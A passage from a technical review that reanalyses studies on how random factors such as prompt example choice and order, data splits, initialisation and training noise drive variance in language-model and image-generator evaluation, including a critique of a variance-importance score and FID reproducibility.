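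The order of the examples gave a less uniform picture. These are its importance scores, with the number of classes in brackets:

| Model | SST2 (2) | CoLA (2) | MRPC (2) | AG News (4) | TREC (6) | SNIPS (7) | DBPedia (14) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5 | −0.47 | −0.33 | −0.79 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 | – |
| LLaMA-2-13B | −0.53 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
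| Mistral-7B | −0.16 | −0.66 | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Zephyr-7B | −0.44 | −0.19 | 0.15 | −0.40 | −0.42 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

On the datasets with two classes, order was mostly unimportant, with an average score of −0.28. It became more important as the number of classes grew, except for Zephyr-7B, which showed no steady trend. Prompt length could also explain this trend, because prompts with more classes contain more examples (four for two classes, 28 for DBPedia). To test this, Pecher and colleagues increased the number of examples per class on the same dataset. This had no consistent effect on the importance of order, so the number of classes looks like the better explanation, although the datasets also differ in subject and difficulty. The extra examples did make the choice of examples less important. For Zephyr-7B on SST2, the score for example choice fell from 0.39 with two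 examples per class to 0.02 with ten.

Dividing by the golden deviation makes models comparable but hides how unstable each one is. On SST2, the choice of examples had a score of 0.57 for Flan-T5 and 0.64 for Mistral-7B, but it contributed 2.1 F1 points for Flan-T5 and 12.1 for Mistral-7B.

Some of that instability may come from how the researchers graded the answers. Mistral-7B sometimes replied "positive (in a negative context)" or called a review neutral, and the researchers counted replies that matched several classes, or none, as wrong. Its average score on SST2 was 67%, compared with 87% for a fine-tuned BERT. Under this grading, a source that changed only how the model phrased its answers, and not its judgement of the reviews, would look important.

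### Results for fine-tuning and meta-learning

For fine-tuning, the researchers used BERT and RoBERTa, which are older and smaller still. The data split had the highest average score, 0.52, followed by label selection with 0.34. Bouthillier and colleagues had also found that resampling the data mattered more than the training seeds.

Data order and initialisation were moderately important on the two-class datasets, with averages of 0.25 and 0.19, and became less important as the number of classes grew. For BERT, the importance of data order fell from 0.45 on SST2 to −0.55 on DBPedia, the opposite of the trend for in-context learning. The researchers trained for up to five epochs on the two-class datasets and up to ten on the others, so the number of classes was not the only difference.

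For BERT on SST2, the golden deviation was 0.970, and the sources contributed 0.937 (split), 0.927 (label selection), 0.852 (data order) and 0.828 (initialisation). These contributions were similar, and varying any one source produced most of the full spread. Squared and divided by the golden variance, the four contributions sum to about 335%, close to the 320% for Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers. On DBPedia, where BERT reached 98.8%, training seeds had little effect, and data order contributed only 0.103 points against a golden deviation of 0.36.

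Pecher and colleagues also tested three meta-learning methods, which train a model on many small tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Data order was often the most important source, but some of these scores are suspect. For the method Reptile on MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs, data order had a score of 1.31. A score above 1 means that the contributed deviation was larger than the golden deviation, which only sampling error should cause if both experiments draw from the same configurations. The average F1 also differed, at 39.9% in the data-order experiment and 61.1% in the golden model. The data-order experiment seems to have used orderings that rarely or never occurred in the golden model, so the score's numerator and denominator describe different kinds of runs.

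### Prompt format and underspecified prompts

Pecher and colleagues treated the prompt format as a systematic choice, something an experimenter sets on purpose, and did not vary it in the golden model for these experiments. Instead, they repeated the analysis for four formats. Their main format states the task and lists the possible answers. The three minimal formats only add a short cue after the text, such as "Sentiment?" or "It was", for the model to complete.

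Changing the prompt format changed the ranking of the sources, and the importance of example order changed the most. On SST2, order was unimportant with the cue "Sentiment?" but important with "It was". Importance scores varied widely between formats for Flan-T5 and less for Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, especially on datasets with many classes. An importance score for order therefore applies only to the prompt format used to measure it, and studies that used minimal prompts could have found much more sensitivity to order than studies that used full instructions.

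Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, examined why minimal prompts are so unstable. They tested ten models with ten minimal prompts and ten instruction prompts on each of seven datasets. When a prompt does not specify the possible answers, a model gives all the label words very low probabilities, so picking an answer by comparing them is close to random. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20–30% between minimal prompts and by only 2–3% between instruction prompts. On AG News, however, minimal prompts gave better accuracy than instruction prompts for every model. Adding two labelled examples per class reduced the variation most consistently.

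That study varies the wording of the prompt but not the order of examples, and it reports plain standard deviations over the ten prompts, so its results don't show what fraction of the total variance wording causes. The golden-model method is also part of Pecher's doctoral thesis, *Citlivosť učenia s malým množstvom anotovaných dát na efekty náhodnosti* (2025).

Other researchers have computed the same two deviations without combining them into a score. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) compares the effects of random seeds and hyperparameters on how well GPT-2 models protect their training data. For seeds, it computes the standard deviation across seeds within each hyperparameter configuration, then averages over configurations. For hyperparameters, it takes the standard deviation of the configuration means. For the larger model at the loosest privacy setting, the result was 0.31 for seeds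 and 0.58 for hyperparameters. The paper describes the variance from seeds as about half that from hyperparameters, but these figures are standard deviations, so the ratio of variances is closer to a quarter.

### Does the order of examples matter?

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) present the strongest challenge to the finding on example order. They crossed ten sets of examples with ten orders and tested 15 models, from small open models to GPT-5 nano. To measure sensitivity to order, they took the standard deviation across orders for each set and averaged over the sets, which gives the contributed deviation. They measured sensitivity to the choice of examples in the same way, with the order held fixed. The averages were 1.97 points for order and 2.25 for choice, a difference of 14%. They concluded that the order can matter as much as the choice of examples.

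This looks like a contradiction, but the two studies report different quantities. Pecher and colleagues subtract the mitigated deviation, while Li and colleagues compare contributed deviations directly. Calculating the same ratio from the published results of Pecher and colleagues brings the two much closer:

| Study and type of task | Choice deviation / order deviation |
| --- | --- |
| Pecher and colleagues, two classes | 1.65 (median of 12) |
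| Pecher and colleagues, four or more classes | 1.01 (median of 15) |
| Li and colleagues, classification | 1.09 (mean) |
| Li and colleagues, generated answers | 1.46 (mean) |

The claim that order rarely matters is based on two-class tasks, whereas all of Li and colleagues' classification datasets have at least four classes. Where the studies overlap, choice and order contribute about equally in each.

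The ratio may still be too close to one. Li and colleagues scored each prompt on 500 test examples. At 60% accuracy, the score on a random sample of that size has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, about as large as the effects they report. The real noise is smaller because every prompt is scored on the same questions, but it affects both measures and makes them look more alike. Tests with many more questions would show how much of the similarity remains.

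The ratio also varies between models. It was 1.67 for Gemma-3 27B, where choice clearly dominated, and 0.85 for GPT-5 nano, the lowest. Newer models can therefore still be sensitive to order, though results from one small commercial model don't show whether the largest ones are.

Order is awkward to treat as a separate source because it has little meaning apart from the examples being arranged. The fifth ordering of one set has no obvious relation to the fifth ordering of another. Li and colleagues therefore sorted each set by label and then alphabetically before permuting it, so that the same permutation does the same thing to every set. Even so, good orders did not transfer between datasets. The best order for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, gave an average accuracy of 14.5% on the harder problems of MATH, compared with 14.8% for a random order and 18.8% for MATH's own best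 order. *OptiSeq* (2025) similarly reports that an order that works well for one model or test question can work badly for another. Most of the effect of order seems to be interaction, as Pecher and colleagues suspected.

Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, give more direct evidence that sensitivity to order depends on the chosen examples. They drew five sets of 20 examples, put each set into 20 random orders and measured accuracy as they added the examples one at a time. Average accuracy levelled off after about eight examples, but accuracy in individual orders kept fluctuating up to 20. They then selected examples that had done consistently well or consistently badly. With either group, order made much less difference than it did with randomly chosen examples, but the random examples gave higher accuracy overall. The experiment supports the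 later studies in which careful selection removed the sensitivity, though it covered one model, Llama2-13B, on one dataset.

The size of the effect also depends on the statistic. *OptiSeq* tried all six orders of three examples and found that accuracy moved by about 17 percentage points in classification and 12 in generating sequences of software calls. These numbers are not directly comparable with a standard deviation of two points. If they are the gap between the best and worst order, they should be about 2.5 times the standard deviation for six normally distributed scores. The standard deviations would then be roughly five to seven points, still well above the average of Li and colleagues. The dramatic cases in the early literature are extremes too, and an average over many example sets can be small even if a few sets are very sensitive.

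Longer prompts may make the order of examples more important again, at least for reasoning. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 worked examples and measured the standard deviation over five random orders. In classification, the deviation was small with many examples, in line with earlier work. In mathematics and in questions about detective stories, where the examples included written-out reasoning, it grew with the number of examples. This happened with both Qwen3-14B, which reasons before answering, and Qwen2.5-14B, which does not.

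Five orders determine a standard deviation only to within about 35%, and each experiment uses the Fixed strategy because it holds the set of examples fixed. Chung and colleagues repeated the measurement on a second, independently drawn set and found the same trends. The second set helps, but a single set can be far from typical, as with Flan-T5, whose standard deviation was 3.014 on one set against an average of 0.869.

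## What the golden-model score measures

For independent sources and many runs, Pecher and colleagues' importance score depends almost entirely on a source's total share. They describe the score as the portion of the golden deviation that the source contributes over and above the other sources, but a score of 0.56 does not mean 56% of anything. They define it through standard deviations and do not mention total shares, so the derivation below starts from their definitions.

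### From deviations to a total share

Let σ² be the total variance and T the total share of the source under study. Each row of the method's table holds all the other sources fixed, so the average variance within a row is Tσ², by the definition of the total share. By the law of total variance, the row means have the remaining variance, (1 − T)σ². Hoyt and Owen (2020) use the same identity in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, where a source's total index is the total variance minus the variance the other sources produce without it.

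With enough rows and columns, the three deviations in the score become

golden deviation = σ

mitigated deviation = σ√(1 − T)

contributed deviation ≈ σ√T

and σ cancels when one divides by the golden deviation:

importance ≈ √T − √(1 − T)

| Total share T | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Importance score | −1 | −0.63 | −0.37 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1 |

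The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when T is more than one half. A score s can be converted back to a share with T = (1 + s√(2 − s²))/2. A score of 0.3 corresponds to a total share of 71% and a score of 0.6 to 88%, so doubling the score here increases the share by only about a quarter.

A source with a negative score can also have a sizable total share. The order of the prompt examples had an average score of −0.28 on two-class datasets, which Pecher and colleagues count as unimportant, but that score converts to a total share of about 31%. The conversion is rough because the average of several scores does not convert exactly into the average of their shares. Order may well matter less than the other sources on these datasets, but a share of that size is too large to ignore.

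### Two biases that lower the score

The contributed deviation only approximates σ√T because the method averages standard deviations instead of variances. This understates T unless every row has the same deviation. If two rows have deviations of 3 and 1, for example, the square of their average is 4, but the average of their variances is 5. Short rows lower the estimate slightly further. For ten normally distributed scores, the usual standard deviation, which divides by nine, is about 3% too low on average, and dividing by ten makes it about 8% too low.

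The mitigated deviation has the opposite problem. A row mean averages only N scores, so the row means differ by chance even if the other sources have no effect. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, give the exact size of the excess when each row draws its own configurations. In the notation used here, it is

excess in the mitigated variance = Tσ²/N

or the contributed variance divided by the number of columns.

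With ten columns, this limits the score to about 1 − √0.1 = 0.68, because the row means would still have a tenth of the total variance even if a source had a total share of 100%. The highest of the 164 scores in Pecher and colleagues' main results for in-context learning and fine-tuning is 0.67. The data split scored slightly higher, at 0.71 and 0.72, in two of their smaller trials, which had only ten rows. The excess matters much less near zero, where a source needs a total share of 53% instead of 50% to get a positive score.

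Their algorithm differs from this setting only in reusing the same N configurations in every row. The source's main effect therefore shifts all the row means equally and adds nothing to their variance. The only excess left is the interaction part of the contributed variance, divided by N, so the full correction is an upper limit.

In one published case, Flan-T5 on the sentence-pair dataset MRPC, the data split had a contributed deviation of 0.926 and a mitigated deviation of 0.119. If every row had used fresh splits, chance alone would have produced a mitigated deviation of about 0.29. The observed value is far lower, as expected if the rows shared their splits and the split acted mostly through its main effect. Interactions can account for only about a sixth of the contributed variance.

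Both biases lower the score, so a source that scores just below zero might score above it without them. For LLaMA-2-13B on the question dataset TREC, the split had a contributed deviation of 2.601 and a mitigated deviation of 2.612. Subtracting the full excess reduces the mitigated deviation to 2.479 and raises the score from −0.00 to 0.03, a difference that is within the noise.

More columns would reduce the excess but leave fewer rows. Zhang and Chen derive the division of runs that minimizes the mean squared error in the variance of the row means. If those means are normally distributed, the best division of 200 runs is about 11 rows of 19 for a source with a total share of 85%, and about 86 rows of two or three for a source with a total share of 20%. Their formula is meant for large numbers of runs and does not subtract the excess, so these figures are rough. Still, they suggest that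 the advice to use at least as many rows as columns suits weak sources better than strong ones.

### Both sources in the two-by-two example are "important"

In the small table of four scores (80 and 84 for initialisation A, 86 and 82 for B), the golden deviation is √5, or 2.24. The deviation across the two initialisations is 3 under the first data order and 1 under the second, which averages to 2. The two orders have equal means, so the mitigated deviation is zero and initialisation scores 2/2.24 = 0.89. The formula would give 1, since initialisation's total share is 100%, and the whole gap comes from averaging deviations rather than variances.

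For data order, the deviation is 2 under both initialisations, and the means for the two initialisations have a deviation of 1. The score is (2 − 1)/2.24 = 0.45, which matches the formula's result for a total share of 80%.

Both sources count as important, although data order has a main effect of zero and fixing it would not reduce the variance on average. A source in another pipeline that caused 80% of the variance on its own and interacted with nothing would also score 0.45, but fixing it would remove that 80%. The score is the same in both cases because it does not depend on how much of a source's total share comes from interactions.

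### Three sources that each outweigh the rest

Flan-T5 on SST2 is the best case to reanalyse, because the published figures come from 100 rows and the full test set. There are two ways to estimate each source's total share from these figures. The first is (contributed deviation / golden deviation)². The second is 1 − (mitigated deviation / spread)², where the spread is that of all the scores in the source's own table. Pecher and colleagues allow this spread in place of the golden deviation when there are enough runs, but warn that it can give incorrect results.

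| Source | Published score | Total share, from golden deviation | Total share, from own table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label selection | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Data split | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Example order | −0.47 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Example choice | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sum | | 2.9 | 2.8 |

The estimates agree fairly well, considering that each method has its own bias. Averaging deviations lowers the first set of estimates, and the excess in the mitigated variance lowers the second. The gap for example order is relatively large, probably because some sets of examples are much more sensitive to order than others, and averaging deviations lowers the estimate more when the rows are unequal.

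Three sources have total shares of around 0.9, so each appears to contribute more than all the others combined. This happens because the mitigated deviation, which is described as the joint effect of the other sources, leaves out every interaction between those sources and the one under study. Those interactions are all included in the contributed deviation instead. The researcher fills in a new table for each source, so an interaction among three sources is included in the contributed deviation of each of them and never in the mitigated deviation for any of the three.

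Without interactions, the total shares would sum to one, so at most one source could have a positive score. The three large shares here also set a minimum for the interaction. Using the estimates based on the golden deviation, 7% of the variance does not involve label selection, 10% does not involve the split, and 10% does not involve example choice. Even if these parts don't overlap, they cover only 27% of the variance, so at least 73% must come from interactions that involve all three sources. The estimates from the sources' own tables give at least 64%.

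The same reasoning limits the main shares. Label selection has a main share of at most about 10%, because any variance it causes on its own must be part of the 10% that does not involve the split. The split and example choice have main shares of at most about 7%. The scores of 0.56, 0.64 and 0.57 are therefore a poor guide to what to fix, since fixing any one of these sources would leave at least 90% of the variance in place on average.

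### Mean dimension

The sum of the total shares is called the mean dimension. It is the average number of sources in a piece of the variance picked at random, with probability proportional to the piece's size. The distribution of that number is the dimension distribution, which Owen (2003) introduced in *The Dimension Distribution and Quadrature Test Functions*.

Hoyt and Owen credit Liu and Owen (2006) with showing that this average equals the sum of the total shares. The mean dimension is 1 if the effects simply add up, and d if all the variance comes from a single interaction among all d sources.

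For Flan-T5 on SST2, the mean dimension is 2.9, meaning that a unit of variance involves 2.9 of the four sources on average. On the same dataset, it is 2.7 for LLaMA-2-13B, 3.0 for Mistral-7B and 2.6 for Zephyr-7B, using the spread in each source's own table. If the fixed configurations for Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers were typical, their 320% is a mean dimension of 3.2, also out of four. In Jordan's long training runs, the mean dimension is close to the maximum of three.

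These values are high for so few sources. Hoyt and Owen measured the mean dimension of a neural network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels. It was between 1.35 and 2.0 for the values that enter the network's final layer, so the pixels affect those values mostly alone or in small groups. The comparison is loose because a pixel is a very different input from a random seed, but the result shows that neural networks do not always produce high-order interactions among their inputs.

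The mean dimension cannot be below one, so it can also help identify bad estimates. For Flan-T5 on MRPC, the squared ratios based on the golden deviation sum to only 0.65. The golden deviation was 1.32 or 1.33, while the scores in the split's table had a spread of 0.94, so the two experiments must have sampled rather different runs. Using each source's own table gives a more plausible sum of 1.2, of which the split contributes 0.98.

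### The prompt examples as the likely cause

The high mean dimension on SST2 probably comes from the way the pipeline chooses the prompt examples. The data split first divides the dataset 80/20 into training and test data. Label selection then picks 1,000 of the training samples. Finally, example choice draws two examples per class from the labelled training samples, which gives four for SST2.

Changing the configuration at any of the three steps usually changes all four examples. The same configuration of example choice also picks different texts when the labelled samples change. If the score depended only on which examples ended up in the prompt, and any change produced a fresh random set, each of the three sources would have a main share close to zero and a total share of 100%, so their total shares would sum to 3. The observed sum is 2.7.

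This is an inference from the described procedure and the published deviations. Pecher and colleagues did not test it directly, for instance by grouping the runs by their final examples, but some of their other results fit it. Fine-tuning has no example-choice step, so only the split and label selection determine the training examples. If the inference is right, then on DBPedia, where training seeds matter little, the total shares should be close to one for these two sources and close to zero for initialisation and data order. The own-table estimates for BERT are 0.87 each for the split and label selection, 0.17 for initialisation and 0.12 for data order, which sum to 2.0.

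The examples in the prompt hardly affect Flan-T5's score on MRPC, where label selection and example choice have total shares of only 0.09 and 0.07, but the split still has 0.98. The split also changes the test data, and test-set noise could easily produce a spread of about one point at this level of performance. The split's high scores on SST2 (0.64) and MRPC (0.61) therefore probably have different causes, since on SST2 the split acts mainly by changing the prompt.

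If the explanation is right, the mean dimension on SST2 reflects how the researchers divided up the pipeline as much as it reflects the model. If they treated the three steps as a single source, "the examples and data", that source would have a total share of at least 0.93, example order would keep its 0.15, and the mean dimension would fall to about 1.1 with no change in the scores. The method allows this because the configurations under study can be combinations from several sources. Grouping also helps when sources are dependent, though dependence raises separate problems.

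### What the score is still good for

Apart from the two biases and sampling error, the score ranks sources by total share, which is the right ranking for deciding which sources a study can leave out. For Flan-T5 on MRPC, example order scored −0.79, which corresponds to a total share of about 4%. A researcher could fix the order in that setting and lose very little of the variance.

The score is also useful for comparing settings with different amounts of variation. On SST2, Flan-T5 and Zephyr-7B have nearly equal scores for example order (−0.47 and −0.44), even though reordering the examples contributed almost twice the deviation for Flan-T5 (0.869 points, compared with 0.456). Zephyr-7B varied less overall, and order had a similar total share in both models (0.20 and 0.24, from their own tables).

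Such comparisons require the same sources of randomness in each setting, since adding a source changes the total. They also require the same number of columns, because the excess in the mitigated variance depends on that number. Pecher and colleagues recommend finding how many rows and columns each setting needs, then using the largest numbers for all settings.

A score of zero is an arbitrary dividing line because it only marks a total share of one half, and a source with 45% hardly differs from one with 55%. Reporting the total share itself would avoid this problem and require no additional runs, because the mitigated deviation and the spread of the table are already available. To get the main share, one can average each column over the rows, since every row uses the same configurations, then take the variance of the column means and subtract the part due to chance. This calculation requires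 the individual scores, but the published summaries contain only row statistics.

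## Retraining image generators: initialisation, data order and training noise

In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained several hundred image generators, using about 100,000 GPU-hours. They measured the full spread of results, varied each training source of randomness alone, and then ran a crossed experiment on the same type of network. The crossed experiment gave rather different results from varying one source at a time, so the comparison shows how far one-at-a-time experiments can be trusted.

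### The Fréchet Inception Distance

The usual score for an image generator is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). The generator produces 50,000 images, and Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise objects, turns each image into a list of numbers called features. It does the same for a set of real images. FID treats each set of features as a multidimensional normal distribution and measures the distance between the two:

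FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^½)

Here m and C are the mean and covariance of the generated images' features, m_w and C_w are those of the real images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (m − m_w)² + (s − s_w)², where s and s_w are the standard deviations. If the means differ by 0.5 and the standard deviations by 0.2, the FID is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

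FID is biased when computed from a finite number of images, and the bias depends on the generator. Generating another 50,000 images does not remove this bias, so the standard deviations below describe only chance variation around a biased value.

Heusel and colleagues trained each image generator eight times and plotted the mean, best and worst FID. According to Dufour and colleagues, most papers now report one number from one trained network.

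### Retraining against resampling

Dufour and colleagues studied SiT, a family of image generators trained by flow matching. Each training step mixes fresh random noise into the training images, and the network learns to turn the noise back into an image. This training noise is a source of randomness alongside the initialisation and the data order. Generating images after training adds another source, because each image starts from random noise set by a sampling seed.

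The main experiment used SiT-B/2, the second smallest of four sizes, trained for 400,000 steps on ImageNet photographs. The researchers trained 25 networks with different seeds and scored each with ten sampling seeds. The 250 FID scores averaged 34.7 and ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. Scores from the same network had an average standard deviation of 0.137, while the 25 network means had a standard deviation of 0.438, which is 3.2 times as large.

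The contrast is greater in variances. Each network mean averages ten scores, so the variance between the means includes a tenth of the sampling variance if every network has its own sampling seeds. Subtracting that tenth leaves a variance of 0.190 for training, compared with 0.019 for sampling. If someone trains one network and scores it once, training accounts for 91% of the variance in the result. An error bar from resampling the same network reflects only the other 9%.

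The proportion depends on the metric. Dufour and colleagues rescored the images with five other metrics, and the same correction gives these shares:

| Metric | Training deviation / sampling deviation | Training's share of the variance of one score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FID with DINOv2 features | 4.82 | 96% |
| FID with Inception features | 3.19 | 91% |
| Density | 1.41 | 65% |
| Precision | 1.14 | 55% |
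| Coverage | 1.12 | 54% |
| Recall | 0.28 | 0% |

DINOv2 is another image-recognition network. Precision and density measure whether generated images lie close to real ones, and recall and coverage measure whether real images have generated ones nearby. The generators' mean recall scores had a standard deviation of 0.0012, but sampling noise alone would produce about 0.0014, so there is no sign of training variance. Recall is unusually noisy because it defines "nearby" by drawing a neighbourhood around each generated image, and a new sampling seed moves all the neighbourhoods at once.

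### One training source at a time

To divide up the training variance, the researchers varied one of the three seeds at a time and fixed the other two. They also retrained with all three seeds fixed to control for hardware noise. Their reference is "vary-all", in which all three seeds vary. Its variance is a proper total for calculating each source's fraction, unlike the data-resampling baseline of Bouthillier and colleagues. Every run uses the same training images, so the total excludes variation from collecting different data.

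| What varies | Networks | Standard deviation of FID | Fraction of the vary-all variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three sources | 25 | 0.438 | 1 |
| Training noise | 25 | 0.336 | 0.59 |
| Initialisation | 25 | 0.294 | 0.45 |
| Data order | 24 | 0.221 | 0.25 |
| None (same seeds) | – | 0.047 | 0.01 |

The control shows that hardware contributes almost nothing here. The standard deviation of 0.047 is close to the 0.043 expected from averaging ten sampled scores (0.137/√10), so the networks themselves may have hardly differed. In Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, by contrast, low-level GPU operations alone produced 72% of the full variance.

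The three fractions sum to 1.29. Each estimates a total share, so a true sum above one would mean that the sources interact. The seeds are drawn separately, so when Dufour and colleagues conclude that the sources are "not independent", they mean that the sources interact. The conclusion turns out to be right, but these runs are too few to establish it.

### Whether a sum of 1.29 is really above one

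A standard deviation estimated from R runs has a relative error of about 1/√(2(R − 1)). *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) uses this formula to judge whether two AI agents really differ in stability. With 25 networks, the error is 14%. Squaring a quantity doubles its relative error, so each variance in the table has a relative error of about 29%.

Every fraction divides one such variance by another. The fraction for training noise is therefore 0.59 give or take 0.24. For the sum of the three fractions, the errors combine as

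√(2/24) × √(0.59² + 0.45² + 0.25² + 1.29²) ≈ 0.44

The last term is the largest because it comes from the vary-all variance, which is the denominator of all three fractions. If those 25 networks happened to be slightly too similar, all three fractions are too high. The sum is 1.29 ± 0.44, so it exceeds one by only two thirds of a standard error. The researchers would have needed more than 200 networks in each condition for an excess of this size to be twice its standard error.

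The sum also exceeds one for DINOv2 FID, precision, density and coverage, ranging from 1.15 to 1.42. Dufour and colleagues treat this agreement across metrics as support for the result, but the metrics are all computed on the same networks, so a vary-all group that was too uniform by chance would raise most of the sums together.

A fourth condition shows that the fractions are unreliable. When the researchers fixed the initialisation and varied both the training noise and the data order, the variance was 35% of the vary-all value (the standard deviation was 59%). Varying the noise alone had given 59% of the variance. On average over all the settings that could be held fixed, varying an extra source cannot lower the variance, so either chance or an untypical fixed setting must explain the drop. The fractions for initialisation (0.45) and for the other two sources together (0.35) also sum to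 0.80, although the true total shares of two groups that cover every source must sum to at least one.

### Ten initialisations by fifteen pairings

The crossed experiment gives much better evidence of interaction. Dufour and colleagues trained a network for every combination of ten initialisations and fifteen pairs of one data order and one training-noise seed. They scored each network with about eleven sampling seeds. Two of the 150 networks failed to train.

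If the effects of initialisation and pairing simply added up, a good initialisation would lower FID by the same amount in every pairing. The ten initialisations would then have the same ranking in all fifteen pairings, apart from measurement noise. Kendall's W measures how well such rankings agree. For m rankings of n objects, one adds up the ranks of each object and calculates

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

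where S is the sum of the squared distances of these totals from their mean. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical. Random rankings give 1/m on average, which is 0.07 for fifteen.

The observed value was 0.41. The initialisation with the best average came first in only 5 of the 15 pairings, and the one with the worst average came last in 8. Most of the ten initialisations ranked in the top three in at least one pairing and in the bottom three in another.

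Measurement noise is too small to explain this reshuffling. Scores within a cell had a median standard deviation of 0.149, so the average of eleven scores has a standard error of about 0.045. The average FIDs of the ten initialisations ranged from 34.49 to 35.27, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.25 across initialisations. If the effects of initialisation were additive and of that size, a measurement error of 0.045 would still leave W at roughly 0.95.

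The table has only one network per cell, so it cannot by itself show whether the reshuffling came from interaction or from differences between training runs with identical seeds. The same-seed control rules out the second explanation, because those runs differ by at most 0.047. The evidence is therefore stronger than in the ten-by-ten language-model experiment described earlier, which also had one run per cell.

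The rankings also allow a rough estimate of the interaction's size. The average rank correlation of the initialisations between two pairings was 0.36. For roughly normal scores, this is close to the main effect's fraction of the variance between initialisations within a pairing. One can also rank the fifteen pairings separately for each initialisation. These rankings had a W of 0.11 to 0.13, when random rankings would give 0.10, so their average correlation was only about 0.02. Writing V_I, V_P and V_IP for the variances due to initialisation, pairing and their interaction,

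V_I / (V_I + V_IP) ≈ 0.36

V_P / (V_P + V_IP) ≈ 0.02

Solving these attributes about 36% of the variance to initialisation alone, 1% to the pairing alone and 63% to the interaction. The last figure includes a percentage point or so of measurement noise. With only ten initialisations, the percentages could be well off, but they fit the other published numbers. Combined with the vary-all variance, they predict a gap of about 0.85 between the best and worst initialisation averages, and the observed gap was 0.78.

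Some initialisations seem to be better than others on average. Averaged over the pairings, the results for the ten initialisations have a range more than twice the 0.35 or so expected by chance if initialisations did not differ. Dufour and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the initialisations as "nearly interchangeable" after this averaging. In Jordan's long training runs, by contrast, all the variance appeared to come from the three-way interaction. The experiment cannot show whether initialisation interacts with the data order, the training noise or both, because each pairing changes the data order and the noise together.

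### Overestimating a source and understating the spread

The paper warns that one-at-a-time runs overestimate a source's contribution, and it also says that they understate the spread a practitioner sees. Both statements can be true because they compare the same measurement with different quantities.

A one-at-a-time run estimates a source's total share, which includes interactions, so it overestimates the main share, which leaves them out. A total share cannot exceed one, and it is below one if the other sources have any effect of their own. The spread with one source varying is then, on average, smaller than the spread with all of them varying. In the SiT runs, the standard deviation was between 0.221 and 0.336 when a single source varied, compared with 0.438 when everything varied.

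The estimates from the crossed experiment show how far apart the two shares can be:

| | Main share | Total share | Fraction from the one-at-a-time runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initialisation | 36% | 99% | 45% |
| Data order and training noise together | 1% | 64% | 35% |

Both values in the last column are far below the total shares they should match. Sampling error explains part of the gap, since each condition had about 25 networks. The rest may be due to the fixed settings, because the one-at-a-time runs used a single pairing and a single initialisation, which may have been less sensitive than most.

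The distinction also matters for Dufour and colleagues' smaller claim that fixing the initialisation removes only 33% of the baseline variance. They appear to have subtracted 67% from 100%, but 67% is the standard deviation that remains when only the initialisation varies. When the initialisation was fixed and the other two sources varied, 35% of the variance remained, so fixing this particular initialisation removed 65%. The average reduction over ten initialisations is about 36%, which happens to be close to the published figure.

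### What this means for reported FID gains

Dufour and colleagues tested whether larger models or longer training would reduce the variation in FID between networks. They trained 19 to 25 networks at each of the four sizes for up to 2 million steps and measured FID at 19 checkpoints. The standard deviation between networks stayed between 0.74% and 2.06% of the mean FID, with a median of 1.30%. As FID improved with more training, the standard deviation shrank roughly in proportion.

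For an average over N trained networks, the 95% confidence interval is then about ±2.5% of the FID, divided by √N. A single network with an FID of 15 has an interval of ±0.38, while published methods often differ by 0.1. The paper recommends at least 25 networks to get the interval below ±0.1, though by its formula 15 are enough for one method. Comparing two methods to that precision takes about 30 networks each, because both averages are uncertain.

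The paper's advice to treat any gap below about 2% as inconclusive is, if anything, too lenient for studies that report one network per method. The difference between two networks trained with the same recipe has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.3%, or 1.8%. If scores are normally distributed, two such networks will differ by more than 2% about 28% of the time. Elsewhere the paper gives a threshold of 3–4%, which is close to the 3.6% needed for the usual 95% level.

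Reporting only a few training runs gives limited evidence about sensitivity to the seed. *Midpoint Generative Models* (2026) reports FIDs of 2.27, 2.24 and 2.29 for three training runs on small photographs, and concludes that the method has low sensitivity to the seed. The standard deviation is small in absolute terms, but it is about 1.1% of the mean, which is similar to SiT's. Three runs determine a standard deviation only to within about 50%.

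Classifier-free guidance is a setting that pushes each generated image towards its requested class. Tuning it for every combination of training and sampling seed reduced the average FID from 34.7 to 7.4 and the relative standard deviation between networks from 1.26% to 0.67%. Training still accounted for about 77% of the variance of a single score. Guidance also changed which networks scored best, and 8 of the 25 moved by at least five places in the ranking. With DINOv2 features, the same tuning did not reduce the relative standard deviation, which was 0.86% before and 0.94% after.

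A lucky seed can also be mistaken for a gain in training efficiency. At each network size, the luckiest network reached the unluckiest one's final FID with 1.2 to 2 times less training, using the same recipe. A 1.3-fold speed-up reported from one run per method may therefore be due entirely to the seed. Developers cannot easily drop unlucky runs early, because the ranking at 200,000 steps had a correlation of only 0.39–0.61 with the ranking at 2 million.

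All these thresholds come from one family of generators on one dataset. The largest model tested, SiT-XL, is small by commercial standards, and the spread could differ for much larger generators.

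## Fitting one model to all the scores: prompts, language models and repeated runs

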